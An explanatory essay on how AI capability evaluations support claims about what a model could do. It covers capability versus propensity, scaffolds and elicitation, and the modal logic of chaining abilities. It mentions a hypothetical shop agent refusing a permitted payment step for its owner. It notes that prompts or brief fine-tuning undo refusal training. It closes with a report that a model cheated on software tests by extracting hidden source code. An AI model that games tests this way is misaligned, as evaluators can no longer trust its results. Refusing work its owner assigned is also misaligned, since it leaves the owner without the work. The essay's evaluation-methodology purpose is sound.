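# Composing capability evaluations to infer what an AI model could do

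## What it means to say that a model could do something

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and independent researchers run their own, often to learn whether the model could do something dangerous or help a person do it. Many of the tasks they care about are hard to test whole, so evaluators test parts of a task and use the results to infer whether the model could do all of it. Whether that inference is sound depends first on what it means to say that a model "could" do something.

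A language model is a function that takes a sequence of text fragments and assigns a score to every fragment that might come next. To generate text, software picks a fragment according to the scores, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Some of the text it generates consists of commands, which software carries out, and the results become new input. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, stores notes and determines when the loop ends. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a test by using prompts, tools, more computation or further training.

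Suppose an agent's owner asks it to open a small online shop and run it without human help. The agent has to rent a server, deploy the shop's website on it, connect a payment service, and keep everything running for 30 days. It starts with a browser, a command line, an email account, a bank card and the papers of a registered business. It succeeds if customers can order and pay for the whole 30 days.

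Agents already do roughly this kind of job. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's App Store review. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés where agents deployed by the company Andon Labs make the decisions and hire people for the physical work.

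### Behaviour, capability and propensity

Suppose the agent rents the server and deploys the site, then stops at the payment service, writing that it should not accept a contract in its owner's name. Its behaviour is what it did in that particular context. A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if someone set it the task. A propensity is something the model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from propensity in the same way. The agent's refusal is good evidence about its propensity but hardly any evidence about whether it could have connected the payments.

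A little arithmetic keeps the three apart. If successes count only when they come from an attempt, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

A model's overall success rate on a task summarises its behaviour. It is the product of how often the model attempts the task, which is a propensity, and how often it succeeds when it does, which comes close to what people mean by capability. If an agent refuses a payment step in 90 of 100 runs and succeeds in 8 of the other 10, its success rate is 8 percent overall and 80 percent when it attempts the step, though ten attempts are weak evidence for the second figure.

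Predicting what a model will do requires knowing both its capabilities and its propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the two with differently shaped curves. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity for a given task. For example, an agent running a shop might be too cautious to open a payment account, or so reckless that it signs up with a fraudulent provider. Predictions that combined capabilities and propensities beat predictions from either alone, though how much they gained depends on the task. Romero and colleagues attribute the gain to the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions cannot be answered from the accompanying passage.

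### What "trying" and "reliably" can mean

The phrase "if someone set it to do it" leaves a problem, because a model may produce the right result while doing something else. The fullest treatment is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, which begins with accounts that fail. One success cannot be enough, because a program that picks every word fragment at random has a tiny chance of printing any text, including a correct proof, and nobody would say it can write proofs.

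A better account requires reliable success under some set of background conditions, such as the prompt, tools and settings. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners have this account in mind, but they reject it too. In their hypothetical example, a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without doing any addition. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. It did so largely through crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores dropped on examples built to break those rules.

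So they add a condition. A model M is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X across the relevant inputs when the best explanation of its output is that it aims at doing X. They describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying" to do X, without making any claim about intentions or consciousness.

Harding and Sharadin also offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not. For example, a model that is adding will change its answer to "what is 23 + 34" when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test, computes the success rate on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions to see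 whether the model succeeds reliably under any of them. They warn that if most outputs are discarded, the verdict rests on a small share of the outputs.

The test works better for doing sums than for building a shop. An agent that builds the same shop twice will write different code each time, so requiring the output to stay the same is too strict. An evaluator would have to compare what the two shops do, or read the agent's logs. Harding and Sharadin grant that the test is coarse, and that for some capabilities almost any change to the input is relevant. They leave open what the right test would be for larger systems that contain a language model.

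"Reliably" has no fixed threshold either, because the success rate required depends on the purpose. A shop owner might want success 95 times in 100, but Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. Reliability also covers variation both across cases (a shop for candles, a shop for used books) and across repeated runs of the same case, and a model can be consistent across one but not the other.

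Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this training changes how often a model tries, but not how well it does when it tries. Carefully chosen prompts get around the refusals, and a little further training undoes them. If a model needs very little extra training to do X, that is indirect evidence that it could already do X before that training.

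If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try a task, the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say the model had lost the ability. Philosophers know this problem from human cases, such as the nervous dancer who dances well until she tries to. Harding and Sharadin can revise the conditional so that a model is able to do X if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically end up doing X. For a text model, they measure "practically available" by how probable the model is to produce the action. This revision settles whether a fixed model has the ability, but it is less reassuring about a model that others can retrain, since retraining can make the missing action probable again.

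### The conditions are part of the claim

By this definition, a model could do a task if it succeeds under *some* set of conditions, so a poor result under one set proves little. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same tasks, which required web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points. This gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The weakest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the structure of the scaffold's loop may not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold, but the data went against this.

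An evaluator who reports a capability without the elicitation behind it has reported only a fact about a testing configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what to report: how the evaluator accessed the model, its settings, tools, and budget of text or queries, and the computing hardware where that matters. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. That is the right way to read a carefully run test, except that memorised answers and lucky guesses can also push a score above the model's capability.

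Evaluators also have to decide what they are testing. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat the scaffold as a background condition, unless the scaffold is so complex that it makes sense to speak of a new model. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, speak instead of AI systems, which include standing prompts, scaffolding and databases the model can consult. So "the model can do it with this scaffold" and "this system can do it" may describe the same result.

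What surrounds the system matters as well. Sharkey and colleagues use the word affordances for the resources and opportunities for acting that are available to it, such as internet access or, for the shop agent, a bank card. They distinguish:

- **absolute capabilities**: what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances;
- **contextual capabilities**: what it could do right now, with the affordances it has;
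- **reachable capabilities**: its contextual capabilities, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it stands.

Their example is a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Six-digit addition is not one of its contextual capabilities, but it is a reachable capability because the system could find and use an online calculator. Similarly, a shop agent without a bank card cannot rent a server now, but renting one is a reachable capability if the agent can write to its owner and ask for a card. An agent stored unused keeps its absolute capabilities but has no contextual capabilities.

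Taken literally, "any hypothetical set of affordances" is very broad. If the affordances include a contractor who opens shops on request, opening a shop is an absolute capability of almost any system that can send an email. A usable claim therefore has to specify which affordances it assumes. Reachable capabilities raise a different problem because they rest on a chain of claims, such as that the system could get to the calculator and that, once there, it could add. There are formal rules for when such a chain implies that the system could add.

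### From parts to the whole

An evaluator can find out whether an agent can run the shop by letting it try, but some tasks can't be tested this way. Harding and Sharadin give the example of synthesising new pathogens, a capability that no standard benchmark will suit because it would be dangerous even to train a model that might have it. For dangerous tasks of this sort, Google DeepMind uses a suite of tasks that stands in for the capabilities a misuser would need, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Other tests would be illegal, since breaking into a stranger's network is a crime even when it is done only to measure something. Safety testing that isn't a crime can still breach a developer's terms of service, so Kapoor and colleagues want developers to grant outside evaluators legal safe harbours.

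Cost also limits how often experiments are repeated. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, and an experiment at Anthropic in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, so nobody repeats such experiments hundreds of times. Even 100 attempts can miss a rare success. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 100 attempts will contain no success about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). That success rate would still matter to someone who can afford a million attempts.

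Evaluators in this position rely on composed claims, conclusions about a whole task that they draw from results on its parts. One form runs: *it can do the parts, so it could do the whole*. The other runs: *it cannot do a part, so it could not do the whole*. Write C₁ to C₄ for the capabilities to perform the shop's four steps, and W for the capability to open and run the shop. Arguing from success on the parts requires

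(C₁ and C₂ and C₃ and C₄) → W,

which means that the parts are jointly sufficient. Arguing from failure at, say, the payment step requires

W → C₃, or equivalently, not C₃ → not W,

which means that the failed part is necessary. Neither premise follows from the other. Being able to read is necessary for running the shop and nowhere near sufficient, while the four steps might be sufficient although another route would have done as well.

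An agent that performs all four steps in one run has opened and run the shop, but the premise of joint sufficiency is about capabilities. Evaluators may have tested each capability separately, from a clean start, with the right files in place. In the whole task, the agent has to create those starting conditions itself and carry passwords, addresses and decisions from one step to the next. The App Store agent lost track of credentials it had received earlier, asked for help, and then found the stored key and used it without trouble. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent could still authenticate but that its record of its own situation had failed. A separate test of logging in would not have revealed that failure.

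Models may also use a skill less fully inside a larger job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of a small set. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every reading was noisy. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers took the errors from that test, simulated 10,000 tower choices made with errors of that size, and so obtained the result each model should reach if it used its full measuring skill. They then computed

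goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

The predicted result is a composed claim, and a score below 1 means that the model fell short of it. Most models fell short on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task, and prompting one of them to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap. These were early-2025 models without elaborate scaffolds, so the size of the shortfall is weak evidence about current agents.

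Everitt and colleagues attribute the shortfall to propensity. On this reading, the model could build the best tower but will not. This assumes that the model knows how to put the parts together, and they checked the logs and found that it nearly always did. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may come from a lack of capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

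The argument from failure must establish that the model really lacks the part, since a refusal or a poor scaffold can also make it fail the test. It must also rule out every way around the part. Developers rely on arguments of this kind when they say that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a given harm, so missing a workaround can lead them to call a dangerous model safe. For example, if the shop agent cannot connect the payment service its evaluator chose, it might use a hosted shop with payments built in, or pay a freelancer to make the connection, much as the Andon Labs agents hire people for physical work. How necessary the step is depends on how the evaluator has described the whole task. The failure shows that the agent cannot open a shop with that particular payment service and no human help, but not that it cannot sell candles online.

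## Chains of possibility: when "could come to be able to" implies "could"

People often argue that an AI system could do a task because it could acquire a tool or skill with which it could do the task. Claims about reachable capabilities rest on this two-step reasoning. Whether the conclusion follows is an old question in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, where most of the discussion uses examples about tables, pianists and dart players.

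Modal logicians write ◇p for "it is possible that p". The principle at issue is axiom 4:

◇◇p → ◇p

If it is possible that p is possible, then p is possible. Logicians widely accept this principle, as Yagisawa notes in *S4 to 5D* (2017). It is the characteristic axiom of the modal system S4, and S5, the most popular system, also includes it.

Logicians usually examine such a principle using possible worlds. A world is a complete way things could be, and one world is accessible from another if it is possible from there. The formula ◇p is true at a world w if p is true in at least one world accessible from w. Axiom 4 requires accessibility to be transitive, meaning that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. To see why, suppose v is accessible from w, and u from v, but u is not accessible from w, and p is true only at u. Then ◇p is true at v, which makes ◇◇p true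 at w. But ◇p is false at w, so the axiom fails there.

Applied to ability, the axiom would mean that an agent can already do whatever it could put itself in a position to do.

### Being able to learn and being able to do

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle describes two people who both potentially know grammar. One has never studied it but, being human, can learn it. The other has studied it and can use the knowledge at will, as long as nothing gets in the way. The beginner has to learn grammar before parsing a sentence, while the trained person can already parse one. So the beginner could come to be able to parse a sentence but is not able to parse it in the ordinary sense of "able", which means that axiom 4 fails for ability in that sense.

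The philosopher Barbara Vetter, in *Powers, Potentiality, and Modality*, builds a theory of possibility from cases like this. The theory's basic notion is a potentiality, the property of being able to do or undergo something, such as a vase's fragility or a singer's ability to sing. Some potentialities are for acquiring further potentialities. Liquid water cannot break, but it can freeze, and ice can break, so water has what Vetter calls an iterated potentiality to break. Similarly, someone who cannot play the piano but can learn to play it has an iterated ability to play, an example from Casini's *Potentiality and Would-Counterfactuals* (2022). In an example from Werner (2022), Anna could lift 100 pounds only because she could train until she was strong enough.

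An iterated potentiality can have any number of steps. A one-step potentiality for p is a potentiality for p, a two-step potentiality for p is a potentiality for something to have a one-step potentiality for p, and so on. Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, distinguishes the immediate manifestation of an iterated potentiality from its ultimate manifestation. In Anna's case, the immediate manifestation is getting strong enough, and the ultimate one is lifting the weight. The thing that has the last potentiality in the chain need not be the thing that had the first. Vetter uses this to explain how a granddaughter who does not yet exist could be a painter.

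On this theory, it is possible that p if something has, had or will have an iterated potentiality for p, with no limit on the number of steps. Possibility therefore chains, because two steps followed by three are just five steps. One-step potentiality does not chain, since water can become breakable but cannot break as it is. Much of the trouble with "could" comes from proving the many-step claim and then treating it as the one-step claim.

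In ordinary speech, listeners have to work out whether "can" refers to an ability someone already has or one they could acquire. Casini remarks that it would be odd to count "I can play the piano" as true merely because the speaker has working hands and is sitting at a piano. On Vetter's account, the context determines which potentialities are relevant. If a shop owner who plans to open tonight asks whether the agent can take payments in yen, she wants to know whether it can do so tonight. An investor asking the same question about next year would also count an ability the agent could gain from a few weeks of training.

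Things also lose potentialities. A child who grows up can no longer fit through some small openings. The pianist Paul Wittgenstein lost his right arm, and with it the potentiality to play a concerto for two hands, as Vetter points out in *Essence, Potentiality, and Modality* (2021). A chain can therefore break because an early step uses up something a later step needs. If the shop agent has €50, it can rent a server for €40 or register a web address for €20, but after renting the server it can no longer afford the address. The agent must have each potentiality when it reaches the step that needs it, not just at the start.

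### Many small changes

Hugh Chandler and Nathan Salmon argued that axiom 4 fails even for possibility in the broadest sense, where the resources needed for each step don't matter. In *Modal Paradox*, Robertson introduces the problem with a table called Albert. The carpenter could have used a few different nails and still have built Albert. But a table made of entirely different wood, nails and glue would surely have been another table, even if it looked the same.

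Suppose Albert is a table with 100 parts, and that any table could have had up to two different parts and still been the same table. Then there is a possible world where two of Albert's parts are different. From that world, another is possible where two more are different, and so on. After 50 steps, none of the original parts is left. Each world is possible from the one before it, so it is possible that it is possible (with "it is possible that" repeated 50 times) that Albert had entirely different parts. Applying axiom 4 49 times reduces this to a single "possible", which contradicts the conviction that Albert could not have been made of entirely different matter.

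So we must reject at least one of the assumptions. In *Impossible Worlds*, Salmon considers the strict claim that a table's original matter is essential to it, so that it could not have had even one different nail. According to Ren's *Two Modal Paradoxes and Their Solutions* (1994), Salmon's own solution allows some difference in parts but denies that accessibility is transitive. On this view, the last world in the series is possible relative to the world just before it but impossible relative to ours.

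Sarah-Jane Leslie objects that this solution is inconsistent. Her objection assumes that an object's essence is the same in every world where the object exists. In *Modal paradox II* (2021), Salmon constructs an argument for that assumption, which Leslie had not supported, and then finds a fallacy in the argument. *Two Solutions to Chisholm's Paradox* offers a more deflating diagnosis by restating the paradox as a series of conditionals: Albert could have come from this hunk of matter; if he could have come from this hunk, he could also have come from the next; and so on. This argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. The heap paradox involves no modal logic, so a solution about accessibility between worlds may miss what is wrong with the argument.

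If that diagnosis is right, the problem comes from the vagueness of "a few different parts", and axiom 4 may still hold for possibility in general. Under either diagnosis, claims about small changes can't be reliably chained. If a model is a little training away from being able to do X, and a model that can do X is a little training away from being able to do Y, it does not follow that the original model is only a little training away from being able to do Y. After 50 rounds of training, people may also disagree about whether it is still the same model.

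### Possible within a budget

The vagueness disappears if the claim includes a cost. Call p *possible within b*, written ◇≤b p, if some change costing at most b leads from the present state to one in which p is true. The cost can be in money, computation or anything else that adds up. Two steps then combine by a simple rule:

◇≤a ◇≤b p → ◇≤(a+b) p

If the left side is true, a change costing at most a leads from the present state s to a state t where ◇≤b p is true. Another change, costing at most b, leads from t to a state u where p is true. Making both changes leads from s to u and costs at most a + b, so the right side is true.

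Axiom 4 fails for a fixed budget b. From ◇≤b ◇≤b p we can infer only ◇≤2b p, and n steps that each stay within b can use up to n × b in total. The table puzzle has this structure, with a budget of two different parts. If the budget is "any finite amount", axiom 4 holds, because two finite amounts have a finite sum. This is close to Vetter's many-step reading. By that standard the beginner can parse the sentence, because the years of school needed are finite.

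For an example with computation, suppose the shop has to use a payment service that accepts instructions only in an obscure programming language. The model behind the agent has never seen the language. Training it to write the language takes 600 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train models. After that, another 500 GPU-hours of training would enable it to connect the service. Let p be "the model can connect the service". Then

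◇≤600 ◇≤500 p → ◇≤1,100 p.

An owner with 1,000 GPU-hours has enough compute for either round of training but not both. A report could correctly describe each step as "feasible within 1,000 GPU-hours", but a reader who chained the two statements would wrongly conclude that 1,000 GPU-hours is enough for both steps.

The sum is only an upper limit. A single round of training on both kinds of material might need only 800 GPU-hours, because the model learns the language faster by practising on payment code. So the two figures show that an owner with 1,000 GPU-hours can't train the model in two separate rounds, but they don't show that the task is out of reach.

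The 500 GPU-hours also have to be the compute needed starting from the model that the first round of training produces. A figure measured on another model that could use the language from the start may be too low. Further training can also weaken a skill the model learned earlier. If training on payment code makes the model worse at the language, the 500 GPU-hours have to include the compute needed to restore that skill.

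Some costs do not add up in this way. If the agent rents a server for one step and can use it again for the next at no extra charge, adding the two prices counts the server twice. Calendar days add up when one step has to wait for the other, but not when two people can work on the steps at the same time. And "some change costing at most b" means only that such a change exists. If nobody knows which training examples would work, the cost must also include the search for them, which may take far more resources than the final training run.

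### Luck, cards and doing both

Everything so far treats ability as a kind of possibility. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Kenny argues that the two do not obey the same logical rules. Jaster works through the reasons in the book *Agents' Abilities* (2020).

Whatever is actually the case is possible (p → ◇p). The same rule doesn't hold for ability, which is supposed to exclude luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it.

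Ordinary English marks the difference, as Santorio observes in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. You can say of a first-time player, "Ava *can* hit the bullseye on this throw, sometimes beginners are lucky", but "Ava *is able to* hit the bullseye" sounds wrong with the same ending. It also sounds wrong to tell a bad player that she is *unable* to hit the bullseye on this throw, because she might get lucky. So a lucky success refutes "unable" but doesn't establish "able". If a shop agent gets its payment service working once in 100 attempts, an evaluator should not report that it can't connect the service, and has little reason to report that it can.

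Kenny's best-known case involves a pack of cards lying face down. Anyone can draw a card that is red or black. But nobody who cannot see the faces is able to draw a red one, or able to draw a black one. The corresponding rule for possibility is

◇(p or q) → (◇p or ◇q),

and there it holds, since any world in which "p or q" is true is a world in which p is true or a world in which q is true. For ability it fails. Jaster thinks that the dartboard makes an even better example. A player who reliably hits the board is able to hit one square millimetre or another of it, but may not be able to hit any particular one. In *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How* (2022), the example is more extreme still. Any plan at all makes sure that p or not-p, but having a plan does not mean that one can make sure of p or make sure of not-p. Kenny would not count that as an ability, because he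 holds that nobody has the ability to bring about what is true necessarily.

Jaster proposes that an agent has the ability to do something if the agent does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Her full account refines this, but the simple version explains the card example. Someone who intends to draw a red card from a full pack succeeds in half of the situations, and the same goes for black, while someone who intends to draw a red or black card always succeeds. If "high enough" means 90 percent, the person has the ability to draw a red or black card, but neither the ability to draw a red card nor the ability to draw a black one. If 50 percent were enough, the person would have all three abilities, and Kenny's example would no longer be a counterexample. Santorio instead explains the dartboard example in terms of causes. In normal circumstances,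 a fair player's intention to throw is sufficient to make the dart hit the board, but nothing about the player is sufficient to make it hit the top half.

This can break a chain of steps when one step guarantees only one outcome or another. Suppose the shop agent is always able to get a server from hosting company A or hosting company B, but can't influence which one has a free machine. If it can install the shop only on company A's machines, it isn't able to open the shop, even though it passes a test of renting a server and a test of installing the shop on company A's machine.

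Being able to do p and being able to do q also does not imply being able to do both. A person can speak now and can stay silent now, but cannot do both at once. Adding budgets repaired axiom 4, but it does not repair this inference. ◇≤b p and ◇≤b q do not imply ◇≤2b (p and q), because p and q may be incompatible for reasons unrelated to cost. The agent may be able to sell the shop's only sample candle and also able to keep it for the photographs, but it cannot do both, however much money it has.

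### Conditionals that do not chain

People often state abilities as conditionals, such as "if the agent had the payment service's access key, it would connect the service". Some philosophers have defined ability this way. Kittle's *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023) traces the idea from G. E. Moore, who took "she can do it" to mean "if she chose to do it, she would", to later versions that replace "chose" with "tried". Keith Lehrer objected with the example of Larry, who has a pathological aversion to red candy. Larry would take a red candy if he tried, but he is unable to try, and so seems unable to take one. A model that no prompt can get to try a task is in a similar position. Likewise, "if it had the key, it would connect the service" is evidence that an agent could connect the service only if the agent could also get the key.

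Even when every condition is within reach, we cannot chain counterfactual conditionals, which are about what would happen if things were different. "If A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not together imply "if A, then C", although they do in mathematics. Robert Stalnaker illustrated this in 1968 with J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor.

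The account of counterfactuals that Stalnaker and David Lewis developed explains the failure. "If A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Take these three conditionals about the shop:

- If the hosting company had gone bankrupt, the agent would have moved the shop to a new server.
- If the agent had moved the shop to a new server, it would have had the old one as a backup.
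- If the hosting company had gone bankrupt, the agent would have had the old server as a backup.

The first two may well be true, but the third is false. In the closest worlds where the agent moves the shop, the hosting company is still in business. The closest worlds where the company goes bankrupt are further away, and in those the old server is gone. The first two conditionals are about different worlds, so the third doesn't follow from them.

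A small change to the rule makes it valid:

- if A, then B;
- if A and B, then C;
- therefore, if A, then C.

The first premise means that B is true in all the closest A-worlds, so those worlds are also the closest worlds in which A and B are both true. By the second premise, C is true in them, as the conclusion requires. The repaired rule does not support the bankruptcy argument, because it is false that if the company had gone bankrupt and the agent had moved the shop, the old server would have been there as a backup.

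Suppose A is "someone trains the model for 600 GPU-hours", B is "the model can write the obscure language", and C is "the model can connect the payment service after 500 more GPU-hours". Tests on models that already write the language support "if B, then C", but the repaired rule needs evidence for "if A and B, then C", which is about a model that learned the language through those 600 GPU-hours of training. Such a model might write the language well enough to pass a test but know it less thoroughly than the tested models do.

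Conditionals with "could" in place of "would" are weaker. On Vetter's theory, which Casini examines, "if this puddle were frozen, it could break" is true because the puddle has an iterated potentiality to break, and being frozen is an earlier stage of it. On Lewis's account, "if A, then B might be true" means that it is not the case that B would be false if A were true. If "could" works like "might", then "if A, then B could be true" requires only that B be true in some of the closest worlds where A is true. The repaired rule remains valid for such conditionals, but its conclusion is also only a "could". A chain of them may describe only a run of luck. Casini argues that Vetter's theory would need a more precise account of iterated potentiality to yield acceptable "would" conditionals.

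### Plans that work from every state

Yanjing Wang's *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) defines ability in a way that excludes luck and still allows chaining. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It includes the condition ψ because people can know how to do something even when they cannot currently do it. For example, a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake, given the ingredients.

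The formula is true or false on an *ability map*, a diagram of states with arrows for actions. An action may have several arrows leading from the same state, which means that the agent does not control where it ends up. The definition is:

> Kh(ψ, φ) is true if there is a sequence of actions such that, from every state where ψ is true, the agent can always carry out the whole sequence and always ends in a state where φ is true.

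"Can always carry out" means that the next action in the sequence must be available wherever the previous one might take the agent. In one of Wang's examples, someone lost on a floor of a building knows only that they are at one of several places marked p. Moving right and then up leads to safety from every such place, so this person knows how to get to safety. Moving up straight away doesn't count because it works from only some of the places. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket doesn't count as knowing how to win either, because they could not guarantee the result.

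The order of "there is" and "every" matters. Wang imagines a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. Treatment *a* followed by *b* cures the patient if the cause is the first, and *b* followed by *a* if it is the second. For every cause there is a plan that works, but no single plan works for both. A doctor who knows only the symptom therefore does not know how to cure the patient, and the wrong treatment may be fatal. An evaluator overlooks this distinction by trying several prompts on each task, counting only the best result, and reporting that the agent can do all the tasks. There may be no single prompt that works on all of them, and a user facing a new task does not know which prompt to choose.

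Wang's axiom for joining two pieces of know-how is

Kh(p, r) and Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q).

Suppose a plan σ always leads from any p-state to an r-state, and a plan η always leads from any r-state to a q-state. An agent in a p-state can carry out σ and then η. Wherever σ ends, r is true, so η leads from there to a q-state. The combined plan therefore always succeeds, and Kh(p, q) is true.

The proof depends on the word "every" in the definition. The agent may not control which of several states σ ends in, but η works from all of them because it works from every r-state. If know-how required only a plan that works from *some* r-state, the axiom would fail. In the example with two hosting companies, let r be "the agent has a server". The agent can always reach r, and it can open the shop from one r-state, the one with company A's machine. But renting may leave it with company B's machine, where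 its installation plan does not work.

Wang also derives a principle that looks much like axiom 4:

Kh(r, Kh(p, q) and p) → Kh(r, q)

In words, an agent that knows how to reach a state where it knows how to continue to q already knows how to achieve q. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of logics of this kind, describes the principle as a recursive way of expressing that know-how composes. The principle does not settle the case of Aristotle's beginner, who could reach a state of being able to parse sentences, because in Wang's logic the truth of Kh(p, q) never depends on the agent's current state. The ability map is fixed, and an agent does not acquire new know-how, in the sense of Kh, by moving around on it.

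This logic can still describe learning if the map includes it. Let p be "has not studied grammar", r "has studied grammar" and q "has parsed the sentence". If some course of study σ always leads from p to r, and some way of parsing η always leads from r to q, then Kh(p, q) is true, because studying and then parsing always leads from p to q. The definition can also limit the resources a plan uses. If σ never uses more than a and η never uses more than b, the combined plan never uses more than a + b. A beginner then has the ability if the budget covers both the studying and the parsing, but not if it covers only the parsing. So "could come to be able to" implies "could" here, provided that the plans are reliable and the second "could" assumes the larger budget.

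Knowing how to do each of two things does not imply knowing how to do both in this logic either: Kh(p, q) and Kh(p, r) together do not imply Kh(p, q and r). The logic is in some ways stricter than an evaluator needs, because Wang's plans are fixed sequences in which the agent never looks at what has happened, whereas a real doctor would order a test and a shop agent reads its error messages. Wang suggests plans with conditions in them as further work. The reasoning behind the composition axiom also applies to such plans, as long as the agent can tell when σ is finished. It does not apply when a high success rate replaces the guarantee, because some reliability may be lost each time plans are joined.

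The plan σ may achieve more than η requires, because a plan that works from every state with a running server also works from every state with a running server and a saved password. But σ must achieve everything η requires. If the agent's first task ends with a running server, and the test of its next task began with a running server and a saved password, the two results do not show that the agent can do both tasks in a row.

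## Combining results obtained under different test conditions

Even when one task ends exactly where the next begins, evaluators may have tested two different agents. Suppose one team tests whether an agent can build the shop's website, and another tests whether an agent can connect the payment service. Each team reports a success rate of 0.9, under these conditions:

| Condition | Website test | Payment test |
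|---|---|---|
| Model version | March release | May release |
| Further training | none | 500 examples of payment code |
| Scaffold | simple loop | planner with two helper agents |
| Tools | command line | command line and browser |
| Token budget | 5 million, with reused text at a discount | 5 million, with all text at full rate |
| Attempts per task | one | ten, of which one has to succeed |
| Human help | none | a person completes the identity check |

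Nobody has tested an agent that passes both tests. The test condition in each row of the table could account for a large part of a score. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds when the models could use tools. Human help can matter as much. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, people spent eight hours speeding up a training script with the help of one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot measured people and models together, so its results don't show how far either model would get alone.

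Two budgets that look the same can also differ because papers count tokens, the text fragments that a model reads and writes, in different ways. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, and most of what it rereads is cached, meaning that the provider has saved the results of processing it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens but counted output tokens double and cached tokens at a tenth. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counted every token once. A run with 4.5 million cached tokens, 400,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would use 5 million tokens by the plain count, but 450,000 + 400,000 + 200,000 = 1.05 million by the weighted count. So the payment agent in the table may have had only about a fifth of the website agent's budget.

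### Lower and upper bounds

Let S be all the set-ups that a claim allows, and let p(s) be the model's true success rate under set-up s. One set-up that works is enough for "could", so the model's capability is the highest of these rates:

c = max p(s), over all s in S.

Evaluators try only some of the set-ups in S. The best rate they measure can't be higher than the best rate across all of S, so it is a lower bound on c. A low measured rate doesn't show that c is low, because an untried set-up might do better. Elicitation is adequate when no untried set-up would do much better than the best one tried, and the best measured rate is also an upper bound on c only if this condition holds.

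The lower bound assumes that the evaluators have measured p(s) accurately, but picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overestimate it. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 0.5, and an evaluator runs each one ten times. About 85 percent of the time, at least one prompt will score 7 out of 10 or better. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on practice tasks and measuring its success rate on new ones.

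The successes also have to be genuine. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. A success obtained this way is evidence that the model can exploit a test environment, but not that it can write the software. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when the cheating attempts were excluded. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

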